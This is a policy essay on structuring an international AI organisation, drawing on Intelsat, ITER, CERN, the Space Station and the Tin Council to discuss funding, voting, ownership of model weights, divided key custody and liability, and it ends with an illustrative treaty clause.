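For an AI body, contributions in kind would mean chips, computing time, electricity, data and engineers. Computing time has a market price, which makes it easier to value than a one-off magnet. But chips lose value quickly, so a member that delivers them two years late has given much less than it promised. Different makes of chip are also hard to combine in one training run. The treaty could value computing power at its market price on the day it arrives and require cash for any shortfall. ITER's agreement lets members pay cash without asking the council. Better still, the founders could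 make cash the rule and accept equipment only when it meets the director's specification.

### Returning contracts to the countries that pay

Members' cash contributions can return to their own economies if the organisation agrees to buy from their companies. The European Space Agency has a formal rule for this, called geographical return, which compares a country's share of the agency's contracts, weighted by the work's technological interest, with its share of the funding. A country that provides 10 per cent of the funding and whose companies win 8 per cent of the weighted contracts has a return of 0.8. The target is 1, and the agency steers work towards countries that fall too far below it.

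The European Space Agency's geographic return rule, which ties each country's share of contracts to its financial contribution, gives finance ministers a reason to keep paying. It also means that the agency cannot always choose the best supplier, and contractors may split a job between countries to meet the required shares. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness recommended phasing out the rule.

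Intelsat had a weaker version. Its committee and manager had to look for the best equipment at the best price. They had to spread contracts in rough proportion to the quotas only when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery time. A country's quota therefore helped it win contracts only if it had a competitive company.

Intelsat's tie-break would suit an AI body better than the European target. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, so most members would never win a fair share of the largest contracts, however the body steered them. The body could try to compensate by giving each of them a data centre, but every extra site is another place where someone could steal the model weights. It could more safely spread construction, power supply and research grants among members.

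### What an AI body would cost

Curl compared the budgets of twenty international organisations. They ranged from $10 million a year for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research, to $3 billion for the International Space Station. Curl used these figures to estimate that an AI body would need $50–500 million a year to enforce standards and $1–10 billion to run joint research or share the benefits of AI.

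Even $10 billion a year would not pay for a frontier developer. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years, an average of $125 billion a year. In February 2026 Amazon alone planned about $200 billion of capital spending for the year, much of it for AI. These sums overstate the cost of training, since most of the computers will serve paying customers. But a public developer that wanted its models to reach many people would need computers to serve customers too. Curl expected this problem in 2024 and doubted that an international organisation could match the private sector.

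If an AI body spent $100 billion a year and divided the cost as ITER divides construction, Europe would owe about $45 billion a year and the other six members about $9 billion each. Under Intelsat's 1964 quotas, the United States would owe $61 billion and Britain $8.4 billion. CERN's annual budget is less than $2 billion. Governments have paid such sums for wars and pandemics, but never for a shared laboratory. A frontier developer would therefore probably need private investors and Intelsat's practice of repaying capital from user charges.

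A body that studied the risks of AI would be far cheaper, because it could test and adapt existing models instead of training its own. Curl cites two cost benchmarks, a planned six-year, $2.6 billion American programme to give researchers computing power and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that was spending $30 million a year on computing.

Curl also warns against relying on voluntary contributions. They make up more than three-quarters of the World Health Organization's budget, and critics have accused the organization of trying to please donors. An AI body will eventually publish a test result that embarrasses the United States or China, so compulsory contributions should cover its core work, with voluntary ones limited to extras such as one-off reports. The body could also charge for services. Curl calculates that auditing about 45 developers at about $200,000 each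 would bring in roughly $10 million a year, which would help fund a standards body but would be a tiny share of the budget of a body that develops frontier AI.

### Intelsat's votes, worked through

The 1964 quotas were based on forecasts of international telephone traffic. Forethought explains that the forecasts also counted domestic calls over more than two thousand kilometres, which raised the American share because of places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico. The choice of which calls to count therefore affected how power was divided among the members.

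The annex to the 1964 agreement gives the United States an initial quota, and so a share of the votes, of 61.0 per cent. New members could take at most 17 per cent in total, and the founders' quotas shrank in proportion, so each founder kept at least 83 per cent of its original quota. The American share could therefore fall no lower than 61.0 × 0.83 = 50.63 per cent, a narrow majority. Forethought gives the initial share as 60.1 per cent and the guaranteed minimum as 50.5 per cent, but 83 per cent of 60.1 is 49.9, which is below a majority. Its initial figure is wrong, but it is right that admitting new members could never take away the American majority.

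| Votes on the committee | At the start, 1964 | After new members take the full 17 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| Fifteen European signatories | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| New members | 0 | 17.0 |

Ordinary decisions took a simple majority of the votes cast, so the United States, which started with 61 of the 100 votes, could carry them alone. But it could not meet alone, because a quorum required the largest member plus another 8.5 votes. Decisions on fourteen listed matters, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, needed the largest member's votes plus at least 12.5 more, which initially meant 73.5. The other members had 39 votes between them, so they could not pass anything on the list without the United States. A united Europe could also block these decisions, because the United States, Canada, Australia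 and Japan together had only 69.5 votes.

The drafters put a time limit on Europe's veto. If the committee had not settled certain questions about the first satellites within sixty days, the extra votes required fell from 12.5 to 8.5. Canada (3.75), Australia (2.75) and Japan (2.0) together had exactly 8.5, so they could supply those votes without Europe. The Americans had insisted on bringing these three countries into the talks as a counterweight to Europe.

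New members weakened Europe's position further, because the requirement of 12.5 extra votes stayed fixed while the founders' quotas shrank. Once newcomers from outside Europe held about 4.4 per cent and had seats on the committee, they could join Canada, Australia and Japan to supply the 12.5 votes without European help. At the full 17 per cent, the newcomers could supply them alone. Drafters who copy this kind of rule should recalculate it for the membership they expect in ten years, because a veto won in negotiations may disappear as others join. Forethought notes that in practice the committee took most decisions unanimously, though members who can predict the result of a vote bargain with it in mind.

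The 1971 agreement, in force from 1973, ended the American majority on the governing board. No governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes, however much the country used the system. The other governors divided any excess equally, regardless of their own shares. If a country had 52 per cent and there were twenty other governors, each of the twenty gained 0.6 percentage points.

A substantive decision could pass with the approval of either at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, however many votes they held. A member with 40 per cent of the votes could block the first route on its own, since the rest had only 60 per cent, but it needed three other governors to block the second. The largest investor therefore kept a strong position but could not block a decision that all the others supported. For an AI body that expects one dominant funder,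 this is a better model than the 1964 rules.

### Equal votes, weighted votes and the seabed

CERN gives each member one vote. Germany pays about a fifth of the budget but has only one of the 25 votes. The rule has lasted because the members are mostly prosperous European democracies that want the same thing from the laboratory, and losing a vote on a new accelerator doesn't threaten any member's security.

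ITER weights votes by contribution, which gives Europe by far the largest vote. The weights matter less than they seem to, because 12 of the 26 council powers listed in the treaty require unanimity, including those over the total budget, cost sharing, new members and the choice of director-general. South Korea can block these decisions as easily as Europe can. Weighted votes decide lesser matters, such as the annual budget and senior appointments, when consensus fails. Europe, as host, also has to agree to any decision on safety and licensing. An AI treaty could give the same veto to states that host data centres, since their people would live closest to any accident.

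Forethought's note on voting structures reports that, of 266 organisations in the decades after the Second World War, about 45 per cent decided by majority, 35 per cent by unanimity and 20 per cent by weighted votes. Small organisations and those concerned with security were more likely to require unanimity. An allied AI body would be small and concerned with security, so its members will probably ask for vetoes. Vetoes make it easier to persuade states to join but slow down later decisions, which is a serious handicap in AI, where a developer can lose its lead through a delay of six months.

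States with the technology may refuse to join a treaty that gives them too little weight, as happened with the rules for mining the deep seabed. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the minerals there the common heritage of mankind and set up the International Seabed Authority, to which every party belongs, to manage them. The original rules limited production, required mining companies to share technology with the Authority's own mining enterprise, and allowed three-quarters of the parties to amend the system for everyone. The United States refused to sign, and most other industrial states did not ratify. By late 1993 the convention had the sixty ratifications it needed to enter into force, nearly all from developing countries, but almost none of those states could mine the seabed or pay for the Authority.

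In July 1994, a few months before the convention took effect, governments adopted a second agreement that rewrote the mining rules. It dropped the production limits and the compulsory sharing of technology, and divided the Authority's 36-member council into voting chambers. Three of them have four states each: large consumers of the minerals, large investors in seabed mining, and large exporters. Developing states on the council form another. If the council cannot reach consensus, a substantive decision needs two-thirds of the votes and fails if a majority in any chamber opposes it, so three consumer states can stop a decision that the other 33 members support.

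Most industrial states then joined. The United States did not, even though the 1994 agreement reserved a seat for it among the consumers. Forethought's note tentatively attributes this to the lack of weighted voting. That explanation seems doubtful, because the Clinton administration accepted the new voting rules, signed the agreement and sent it to the Senate, which has never approved it. In April 2025 President Trump told officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law rather than go through the Authority. The Authority has near-universal membership but no control over the United States, the non-member most able to ignore it.

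Chambers could still be useful for AI. A treaty might create one for states with frontier developers, one for states that supply chips and equipment, one for the largest funders and one for everyone else. Drafters would need to be careful with small chambers, though. If only the United States and China sat in the developers' chamber, a majority would require both, so either could block a decision alone.

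### A small founding group or a wide one

Small groups negotiate faster. Intelsat's founders took two years to get from the American statute of 1962 to the interim agreement. More than 150 states spent nine years negotiating the Law of the Sea convention, which then took another twelve to enter into force. Some of the difference comes from the subject, since the Law of the Sea talks covered fishing, naval passage and much else besides the seabed. According to Forethought, the Americans decided within a month of the 1962 statute to keep the Intelsat group small by excluding the UN and developing countries, because they feared Soviet delays and expected poorer countries to demand equal votes.

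A small group can also keep secrets more easily. Each new member brings more staff, more officials with a right to information and perhaps more copies of the model. Forethought suggests that an AI project limited to the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, would have fewer trust problems. But it would exclude the Netherlands and Taiwan, which supply essential chipmaking machines and chips. A small membership also does not guarantee secrecy. Urenco's centrifuge designs were stolen even though only three governments were involved.

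The usual argument for wide membership is legitimacy. Advanced AI could change the economy and security of every country, and countries left out would have no say in what a few governments built. A survey cited in Forethought's note on voting offers some evidence on the other side. People who work at international organisations rated regional bodies as more legitimate than global ones, and better at solving problems. But these respondents were insiders, and officials in countries without a seat might answer quite differently.

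Intelsat started small and then grew. UK Parliament's *Special Agreement concluded pursuant to Article II* (1964) lists Algeria, Barbados, Cameroon and Ecuador among the eventual parties to the interim arrangements. Starting small let the founders move quickly. Later members got satellites too, but they had to accept terms that others had written, including the 17 per cent limit, until the permanent agreement replaced them. Latecomers to an AI body would depend even more on a treaty duty to renegotiate, since the founders' technical lead might be insurmountable by then.

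A small allied group would exclude China, at least at first. The Soviet Union could have joined Intelsat as a member of the ITU, but it helped found a rival, Intersputnik, whose treaty appeals to the sovereignty and independence of states. Intersputnik stayed small, partly because Soviet satellite technology was behind. China is much closer to the frontier in AI than the Soviet Union was in satellites, and it already has its own organisation, WAICO. An allied body that excluded China would probably face a serious competitor, and its members would find it harder to justify any delay for the sake of safety.

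A body open to every UN member would admit China automatically, and whether the United States stayed would then depend on the voting rule. If each member had one vote, WAICO's 38 founding members could form a large bloc. If votes were weighted by contribution or use, China could become one of the two largest members. If decisions needed two-thirds of the votes, any member with more than a third could block them. If the United States held 40 per cent of the votes and China 35 per cent, either could block a decision that every other member supported.

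ITER has had this kind of arrangement since 2006. China and the United States each pay about 9 per cent of its construction costs, and each can veto the budget. But commercial fusion power was decades away when they signed, and neither feared that the other would use it to win a war. Forethought says that including China could reduce the race to build AI and the risk of war, but that wide membership makes secrecy harder. Whether to include China from the start depends on the body's purpose. Allies who mainly want a secure developer within a few years have good reason to begin without China, but a body meant to stop a race between the two leading powers needs both as founding members.

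Founders who begin without China can still write the terms of its entry into the treaty. They might require inspections of its large data centres and a promise to train frontier models only in the joint body, the same duties that the founders accept. They would have to leave out Intelsat's limit of 17 per cent for all latecomers, since China is unlikely to join as a permanent junior partner. They would also have to leave out ITER's rule of unanimity on new members, which would let any founder refuse China even after it had met every condition. Admission by a two-thirds vote would make the offer more credible, but only if no founder held more than a third of the votes, and the United States is unlikely to pay most of the costs on those terms.

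## Deciding who owns facilities, inventions and model weights

A member's contribution and votes do not determine what it owns. A government that pays 9 per cent of an AI body's costs could own 9 per cent of every data centre, hold a financial claim on the organisation, or own nothing and only have a right to use the model. Earlier treaties contain detailed rules for buildings, equipment and inventions, but they are much less useful for model weights because weights are easy to copy.

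### From shared satellites to an organisation that owns them

Under Article III of the 1964 Intelsat agreement (UK Foreign Office text), the signatories owned the satellites and their control equipment in "undivided shares", in proportion to what each had paid. Britain's signatory, with a quota of 8.4 per cent, therefore owned 8.4 per cent of every satellite. No organisation existed to hold the property, so COMSAT, as manager, signed the contracts in its own name.

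Shared ownership let the partners start quickly, but it is awkward for a lasting business. In most legal systems, co-owners have to act together to sell or mortgage the whole, so any one of them can hold up a deal. The 1964 terms for leaving were also harsh. A signatory that withdrew had to pay its arrears and a sum towards the future costs of existing contracts. The others took over its quota, and the agreement did not provide for any payment to it in return. Its best hope of recovering money was to transfer its rights and obligations to another participant, which required the committee's approval.

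Article V of the 1971 agreement (United Nations text) made Intelsat itself the owner of the satellites and everything else it acquired. The operating agreement (copy on the Aerospace Corporation's website) transferred the signatories' co-owned property and nearly all their joint debts to Intelsat.

In exchange, each signatory got a financial interest equal to its investment share multiplied by a valuation of Intelsat. The valuation was the original cost of all assets, minus depreciation and debts, adjusted for any return on capital that Intelsat had underpaid or overpaid. If the assets had cost $500 million, with $180 million of depreciation and $20 million of debts, the valuation would be $300 million, and a signatory with 10 per cent would have an interest of $30 million. Intelsat recalculated the shares every March. If that signatory's share rose to 12 per cent, it would pay $6 million,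 which would go to the signatories whose shares had fallen.

Intelsat could now sell a satellite without getting every co-owner's consent. It could also borrow in its own name, though only in exceptional circumstances, and its loans counted towards a $500 million ceiling on capital. A signatory that left was owed money, which Intelsat paid over time, but had no claim to any part of a satellite.

An AI body should own its chips, storage and networks in the same way. Data-centre companies already borrow against their chips, and the body could too, but the treaty should bar lenders from taking any storage that holds model weights. The valuation method would need to change, because a satellite loses value fairly predictably, whereas a model that cost $1 billion to train could be obsolete within a year or worth many times its cost. If the body valued models at cost, new members could buy into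 a successful model cheaply, and the remaining members would overpay anyone who left after a model failed. It would be simpler to leave the weights out of the valuation and share the income from them.

Intelsat could also build separate satellites for members that requested them. Unless every signatory agreed that Intelsat should own these satellites, the members that requested them paid for and owned them. Applying that rule to AI would be dangerous, because a government that paid for a version of the model tuned to its own language would then own a copy of almost everything in the shared model.

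### Land, buildings and what happens inside them

The organisation does not need to own the land under its data centres. Under the ITER agreement (as attached to a US Department of Energy contract), the European side provides the land free of charge. After the last experiments, ITER has up to five years to bring the plant into an agreed condition before handing it to France, along with a fund to pay for dismantling it. France must still use what it receives only for peaceful purposes. An AI treaty could leave the buildings and power lines to the host country on similar terms, but the organisation should first remove or destroy every disk and chip that might still hold part of a model.

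*Article 6 Ownership of Elements and Equipment*, a text from Japan's space agency, JAXA, sets out how the Space Station partners kept separate ownership of what they supplied. A partner may not transfer one of its modules to an outsider unless the others agree beforehand. The article also separates ownership of a module from ownership of the data produced in it. That separation would be useful for AI, because a member that lends the body a data centre, or a cloud company that rents it one, might otherwise claim to own the model trained there.

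### ITER's rules on inventions

ITER's members supply components that their companies have designed, often with technology those companies also sell elsewhere. An annex to the agreement sets out who may use that technology and on what terms. Its definition of intellectual property covers patents, copyright, and know-how that has been written down and kept secret.

The annex then sorts these rights by origin. Participants keep their background intellectual property, which is what they had before the agreement or developed outside it. Generated intellectual property comes from the project's own work. If a member, its domestic agency or one of its contractors generates it, ownership stays with that member's government or the company, as national law determines. ITER owns what its employees and seconded staff generate, and the council decides how to reward the inventors.

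Members cannot keep these rights to themselves, however. The annex requires licences, which become weaker as the use moves away from public research.

| Type of right | Public fusion research by other members | Commercial fusion by other members | Uses outside fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by a member or its contractor | Free and irrevocable licence | Licence on terms no worse than outsiders get | The owner is only encouraged to license |
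| Generated by ITER | Free and irrevocable licence | Licence on terms no worse than outsiders get | The same, since ITER's commercial licences are not limited to fusion |
| Background, not confidential, that ITER needs | Free and irrevocable licence | Best efforts to license it or supply the component | The owner is only encouraged to license |
| Background know-how that ITER needs and the owner keeps secret | Free for ITER to build, run and repair the plant; members must pay | Best efforts to license it or supply the component | The owner is only encouraged to license |

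Suppose a South Korean company invents a new way to weld the vacuum vessel. The company can patent the method in any country. A public laboratory in Japan may use it free for fusion research. A Japanese company that wants to build commercial reactors has to pay for a licence, but the owner must grant one and can't charge more than it charges others. A Japanese shipbuilder can ask for a licence, but the owner doesn't have to grant it. If the South Korean company does not want a patent in India, ITER can apply for one there.

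When two participants create something indivisible together, they own it jointly and have to agree on how to use it. The council must agree unanimously on the rules for licensing companies from non-member countries. All licences continue after a member leaves or the agreement ends.

The annex has suited ITER because members want to learn how to build fusion reactors and nobody can yet sell one. If an AI treaty copied it with "fusion" changed to "AI", few founders would want the result. Model weights are unpublished information in documented form, so they would count as intellectual property. The organisation would own the weights its staff produced, but it would have to give every member a free and irrevocable licence to use them for research, with a right to sub-license them to domestic laboratories. A member could argue that this licence is worthless without a copy of the weights, and it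 would keep the licence if it left the organisation.

### Contractors, publication and national patent law

Intelsat bought from companies that had other customers, and Article 17 of its 1971 operating agreement left ownership of inventions with the contractor. Intelsat took "those rights, but no more than those rights" that it and its signatories needed. It could see everything its contracts produced. Signatories and anyone else in a member state could use the results free of charge for Intelsat's satellites and the ground stations that worked with them, and on fair and reasonable terms for anything else. The 1964 terms had allowed free use only for equipment in the space system itself.

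Article 17 would create a different risk for an AI body than ITER's annex would. A company that trained a model under contract could argue that the weights were "technical information" it had generated. If that argument succeeded, the company would own a model that the members had paid for, and the organisation would have only a non-exclusive right to use it. If the treaty puts weights in a separate category, it can still let contractors keep their patents on cooling systems or programming tools.

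CERN solves the problem by giving most of its knowledge away. Pettenati (2005), in *Open Access to research results*, traces CERN's free distribution of physics papers to the duty to publish in its convention. In 1993 CERN also put the basic software of the World Wide Web into the public domain, which let anyone build on it without a licence. But the duty to publish covers only CERN's own results, and the convention on CERN's website lets member states withhold their own information on security grounds. Under the same terms, a country with a strong AI programme could collect everything the joint body published and share none of its own secret work.

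Patent law is national and a module in orbit is in no country, so the Space Station partners had to decide which country's law would apply there. Under the rule in JAXA's *Article 21 Intellectual Property*, an activity in a module counts as taking place in the state that registered the module. If an American astronaut invents something in Japan's laboratory, the invention counts as made in Japan. The applicable law and the astronaut's contract then determine who owns it. Europe's module has no single home state, so any participating European state may treat an activity there as taking place in its own territory. The Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank records a declaration Italy made on this point in March 2001. An owner can collect damages in only one European state for the same infringement.

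An AI body might train one model in Canada, Japan and the Netherlands at once, and the model's copyright status could differ between them. In November 2025 the High Court in London held, in a case brought by Getty Images, that the weights of an image model were not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it. A week later a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they could reproduce. The facts differed, and neither was a final court, but the same file could be lawful at one site and unlawful at another. A treaty could adapt Article 21 by naming one state whose intellectual property law governs training and storage at every site, though courts in non-member states would not have to follow that rule.

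Article 21 also limits official secrecy. If an inventor on the station is neither a national nor a resident of a partner state, that state may not use its secrecy laws to stop them from applying for a patent in another partner state that protects classified applications. An AI treaty could extend this rule beyond patents and bar a host from classifying a foreign engineer's safety discovery and keeping it from the other members.

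### Why possession of the weights matters more than title

A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in exchange for publishing how the invention works. The body could patent a new training method or chip design, but it would be hard to prove that a rival was using the method inside a closed data centre. Model weights are a list of numbers, which is not normally an invention. Whether copyright covers them is uncertain, since American law requires a human author and an automated process sets the numbers. Trade secret law fits weights best, because it protects valuable information that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, though the protection largely disappears once the information is public.

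A licence can do little to keep model weights under their owner's control, as Meta found in 2023. In February it offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers for non-commercial use. About a week later someone posted them online for anyone to download. Meta had some copies removed but could not regain control of the model, although nobody doubted who had made it.

If a member government took a copy of the model weights, the treaty body would get little help from the courts. Governments are often immune from suit, and no judgment can undo what their engineers learned from the weights. Other members could demand the copy back, but they could never be sure that no others remained. The treaty should therefore let members use the model over a network and require a separate decision to grant any right to a copy.

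### The rights a treaty has to list

A treaty should list the separate rights to model weights and name who holds each one. "Ownership" is too vague a term for a file that several people can use in different ways at the same time.

- To hold the weights is to keep a copy, even an encrypted one. Only the organisation should have this right, at sites that the council has approved.
- To run them is to put the model to work. A member could have a guaranteed amount of computing time without holding anything.
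- To modify them covers further training, which can add skills or remove safeguards. The treaty should state that a modified, compressed or merged version is still the organisation's model, or a member could change a few numbers and claim a new one.
- To copy them includes making backups and loading the model onto more chips. The body needs to do this every day, so the treaty should allow it within approved sites and require a log.
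- To license them is to let someone else exercise any of these rights, subject to export controls. Each licence should state the purpose, place and period, and a general research licence should never include the weights by implication.
- To delete them matters when a model proves dangerous. The council should decide on deletion, but the director should be able to shut the model down first and ask afterwards.

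MacAskill's draft treaty, published by Forethought, makes the organisation the owner of its models and other intellectual property. Releasing weights or transferring intellectual property to a company requires a two-thirds vote. These are sensible defaults, but the draft also has one or more companies develop the models. Their engineers would therefore work with the weights before any such vote, and the draft does not specify what the companies may keep.

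### Outputs and what contractors bring in

Companies that sell AI services usually let customers own what the model writes for them, as far as the law recognises any owner. An AI body could do the same, since a bank, for example, would not use a model if twenty governments could then claim its reports. But the body would have to keep some records to detect misuse, and it should forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs, because a developer with enough outputs can copy much of a model's ability without access to its weights.

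American and British courts have ruled that only a human can be an inventor, so if a model designs a drug with no real human contribution, there may be no valid patent. Whoever runs the model could keep the design secret or publish it, and either choice affects every member. For research that the organisation pays for, the treaty could use ITER's terms, which allow free use in members' public research and commercial use on equal terms. Research that one member or customer pays for could belong to that party, except for findings about the safety of the model itself, which the organisation should be free to share.

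A contractor may also arrive with a finished model. Suppose a company provides its own model and the body spends $5 billion improving it. Nobody can pull the two contributions apart afterwards. ITER's rule for inseparable work would point towards joint ownership and a later agreement between the owners, but by then each could block the other. The parties have three better choices before work begins:

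- The body can train a new model from scratch and license only the company's code. This gives the clearest ownership and costs the most.
- It can buy the existing model outright, in which case the company has to delete its own copies. Few leading developers would accept that.
- It can take a permanent licence to the existing model and own the improved version, while the company keeps the original. The company would know how the body had improved its model, so it could probably repeat some of the work.

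A company offering a frontier model will probably insist on keeping ownership of the original. ITER's agreement requires members and the organisation to identify contractors' background rights in good time, and an AI contract should require this on the first day. The company would list its models, code and datasets, with a digital fingerprint of each file, so that nobody could later claim to have always owned joint work. The list should also show who else has rights in the material, because a company cannot license data that it only borrowed.

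### Divided custody

Rules on possession depend on members obeying them, and a host state has the machines on its own soil. Divided custody is meant to make disobedience technically difficult. The body encrypts the weights, and several members each hold part of the decryption key. MacAskill proposes this for an AGI project, "if technically feasible", mainly so that the United States could not take over the data centres and keep the model. He does not go into the engineering.

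MacAskill's plan has nine founding members and requires two-thirds of them to agree, which means six. It speaks of distributing parts of the weights, but splitting the key is safer, because someone with most of the weights might be able to retrain the rest. Cryptographers have had a good method since 1979, when Adi Shamir published his scheme for sharing a secret. The key is a number, k. A computer chooses five random numbers and forms the polynomial

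f(x) = k + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

with arithmetic modulo a large prime. The first founder receives f(1), the next f(2), and so on up to f(9). Any six of these values determine the whole curve and therefore k, the value at zero. Five values are useless, because for every possible k there is a curve that passes through them.

Any four founders can keep the weights locked by withholding their shares of the key. If they destroy those shares, nobody can ever open the encrypted copy, so a minority could effectively delete the backup, or threaten to. Any six founders can open it, even without the United States, but those six would have no legal power to release the model. Under MacAskill's voting rules the United States has 52 per cent of the votes, so the others could never reach the required two-thirds without it. To make the two rules match, a drafter could split the key in half, give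 one half to the United States and share the other among the remaining eight founders.

Divided custody works well for a stored backup. A thief who steals the disk, or a host that seizes it, gets only unreadable data, and a member that leaves takes only one share, which is useless on its own. But the weights must be decrypted to run the model, and a person with enough control over the machines running it can copy them from memory. The founders would also have to make sure that no official or engineer ever saw the reassembled key.

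One answer is to compute on the divided weights without putting them together, but this is extremely slow. In 2023 a system called PUMA took about five minutes to produce one token, roughly a short word, from a model with seven billion parameters. Later systems are faster, but frontier models are much larger and have to serve many people at once.

Protected hardware is far more practical. Some recent Nvidia chips can keep a model encrypted until it is inside a protected area, and they let an outsider check which software is running before the chips receive the key. This often slows the model only slightly. The founders could release the key only to approved chips running approved software, and only for a month at a time. If a host seized the site, the machines would stop working the first time they restarted after that month ended.

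These protections are vulnerable to anyone with physical access to the hardware, which a host government has. In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a device costing less than $1,000, placed between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors, and with those keys they could also defeat the checks that Nvidia's protected chips rely on. Intel and AMD do not promise to stop such physical attacks. In a 2024 report on securing model weights, RAND judged that no AI developer could yet reliably withstand attacks by the most capable states.

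Other protections rely on the model file being too large to send out quickly. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. If the only outgoing connection carried one gigabyte a day, a thief would need almost three years to send it out, or somewhat less with compression. Anthropic adopted limits of this general kind in 2025. A busy service has to send out more than a gigabyte of text a day, so it would need a higher limit. These limits also do not stop someone from walking out with a disk, so guards and searches still matter.

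Founders can therefore rely on divided custody for backups now. For a running model, divided custody can slow a seizure by the host and make it obvious, but the other members should assume that a determined host could eventually get the weights. They would be safer with a few sites, each with guards and engineers from several countries. They would also need a fast emergency procedure, since the people repairing a dangerous fault may need the key before six governments can meet.

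### A sample property clause

The following clause is illustrative and does not come from any existing treaty. The figures in brackets are for negotiation. Paragraph 2 adapts the Space Station rule that separates ownership of a module from ownership of the data produced in it.

> 1. The Organisation owns all Model Weights that its staff or contractors produce in its programmes. "Model Weights" means the parameters of a trained model, in whole or in part and in any form, including any modified, compressed or merged version.
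>
> 2. Membership, financial contributions and ownership of premises or equipment confer no title to Model Weights and no right to a copy.
>
> 3. Only the Organisation may hold, run, modify, copy, license or delete Model Weights. It may authorise another person in writing to exercise any of these rights for a stated purpose, place and period.
>
> 4. The Council shall decide by [two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the Members] on any public release of Model Weights, any transfer of a copy outside approved sites and any deletion of the last copy. The Director-General may suspend the operation of a model at any time.
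>
> 5. The Organisation shall encrypt stored Model Weights and divide the key among the Members, so that at least [six of nine] must act together to restore it. Members shall use their parts only to carry out a Council decision or under the emergency procedure.
>
> 6. Before starting work, a contractor shall list the models, code and data it brings. It keeps its rights in them and grants the Organisation a permanent licence to use and modify them in its programmes. When the contract ends, the contractor shall delete every copy of the Organisation's Model Weights.
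>
> 7. As between the Organisation and a user, the user owns the output of a model. No user may train a competing model on that output without the Organisation's consent. The Organisation may keep the records it needs to detect misuse.
>
> 8. A Member that obtains Model Weights in breach of this Article shall notify the Organisation at once, stop using them, and return or destroy every copy under the Organisation's supervision.

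## Allocating liability for harm and debt

If an AI body alone owns and holds its model weights, people harmed by the model will seek compensation from it first. Its treaty has to settle what the body owes to outsiders, whether members must pay when it cannot, what members can claim from one another, and how far contractors and users are responsible for their part in the harm. Without such rules, injured people and unpaid suppliers would bear most of a large loss.

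### What the body owes to outsiders

Article 15 of the ITER agreement, as printed in the Official Journal of the European Union, treats debts and accidents separately. What ITER owes a supplier depends on their contract and the law that applies to it. For other damage, ITER must "compensate appropriately" or provide another remedy, but only as far as "the relevant law" already makes it liable. That works for a reactor in France because nuclear law is detailed. The law on harm from AI is unsettled in most countries, so if an AI treaty used the same words, courts would have to decide case by case whether the body owed injured people anything.

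In many cases, claimants would have to prove that the body was careless. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on frontier AI, discusses an American case about cargo lost at sea from vessels without working radio receivers. The court found negligence even though most operators did without radios, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo. The paper argues that courts should judge AI developers by what experts know about the risks rather than by industry practice. Industry practice would be an especially poor guide for a body with the exclusive right to build frontier models, since no other developer would be doing the same work.

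Under strict liability, the injured person has to prove the damage and its cause, but not carelessness. This is fairer to outsiders, who cannot see how the body trains or guards its models. But it does not help them if the body has no money, since creditors should have no claim on the models' weights.

### The Tin Council's unpaid debts

The International Tin Council ran out of money in 1985 and stopped paying its debts, owing banks and metal brokers hundreds of millions of pounds. Governments had set it up in London to steady the world price of tin, and its manager bought the metal when the price fell and sold it when the price rose. The first tin agreement, signed in 1954, gave the council no power to borrow, and its drafters assumed that the stock of tin would always cover any debts. Later agreements allowed the council to borrow.

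The creditors sued the members, which were 23 states and the European Economic Community. In *Australia & New Zealand Banking Group Ltd., et al. v. Australia* (1989), five House of Lords judges unanimously dismissed the creditors' appeals.

The judges rejected the creditors' first argument, that "International Tin Council" was only a name under which the states traded, because a British order of 1972 had given the council the legal capacities of a company. The creditors then argued that the members were liable alongside the council, but in English law only the parties to a contract are liable on it. They also claimed that international law makes states liable for an organisation's debts unless its treaty clearly excludes this. Lord Templeman found "no plausible evidence" of such a rule and added that English courts could not have enforced it. The creditors' last argument, that the council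 had signed as the members' agent, failed because the order let it sign for itself.

The creditors lost because they could not show that the member states owed them anything. State immunity was not the main obstacle. A year earlier, the Court of Appeal had held in *Maclaine Watson and Co Ltd v. Department of Trade and Industry* (1988) that the member states would have had no immunity if they had been liable, because the contracts were commercial.

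Templeman also objected on practical grounds that if every member were liable for the whole debt, the creditors would collect from Britain, where they were suing, and Britain would have to negotiate with the others to get its money back. Some states might offer an equal share, a state that had owed one per cent of the council's capital might offer one per cent, and others might deny that they owed anything. Lord Griffiths agreed with the result but thought the creditors had suffered a "grave injustice". He wanted the governments that had paid for the stock of tin to cover the debts in the same proportions, and said only diplomacy could achieve this. In 1990 the members settled for £182.5 million, far less than the creditors had claimed.

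An AI body could get into the same position without any accident. It might sign a ten-year contract for electricity, or lease chips worth several times its annual budget, then lose a major contributor. The treaty should limit its borrowing and long-term commitments to the amount members have already promised. Templeman noted that anyone who trades with a corporation can ask its members for guarantees. Large suppliers who remember the Tin Council will probably ask for them.

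### When members are responsible for the organisation

The International Law Commission took a similar view of members' responsibility in articles it completed in 2011. The UN General Assembly "took note" of them that December, according to *The Articles on the Responsibility of International Organisations*, but states have not turned them into a treaty. The articles cover breaches of international law, so they don't apply to most unpaid bills or to many accidents.

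Under the Centre for International Law's text of the *2011 Draft Articles on the Responsibility of International Organization* (2011), an organisation that breaks international law must make full reparation and cannot use its own rules as an excuse. Its members must help fund the reparation only as far as the organisation's rules require, so they owe almost nothing if the founders wrote no such rules.

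Membership alone does not make a state responsible. A member becomes responsible if it accepts responsibility towards the injured party or leads that party to rely on it. Even then, the law presumes that the organisation should pay first. Arbitrators applied a similar idea when Westland Helicopters brought a claim against an arms organisation of four Arab states. They found that the members' constant support had led contractors to trust that the organisation could meet its commitments. Governments that regularly promise to back a small AI body could create the same expectation.

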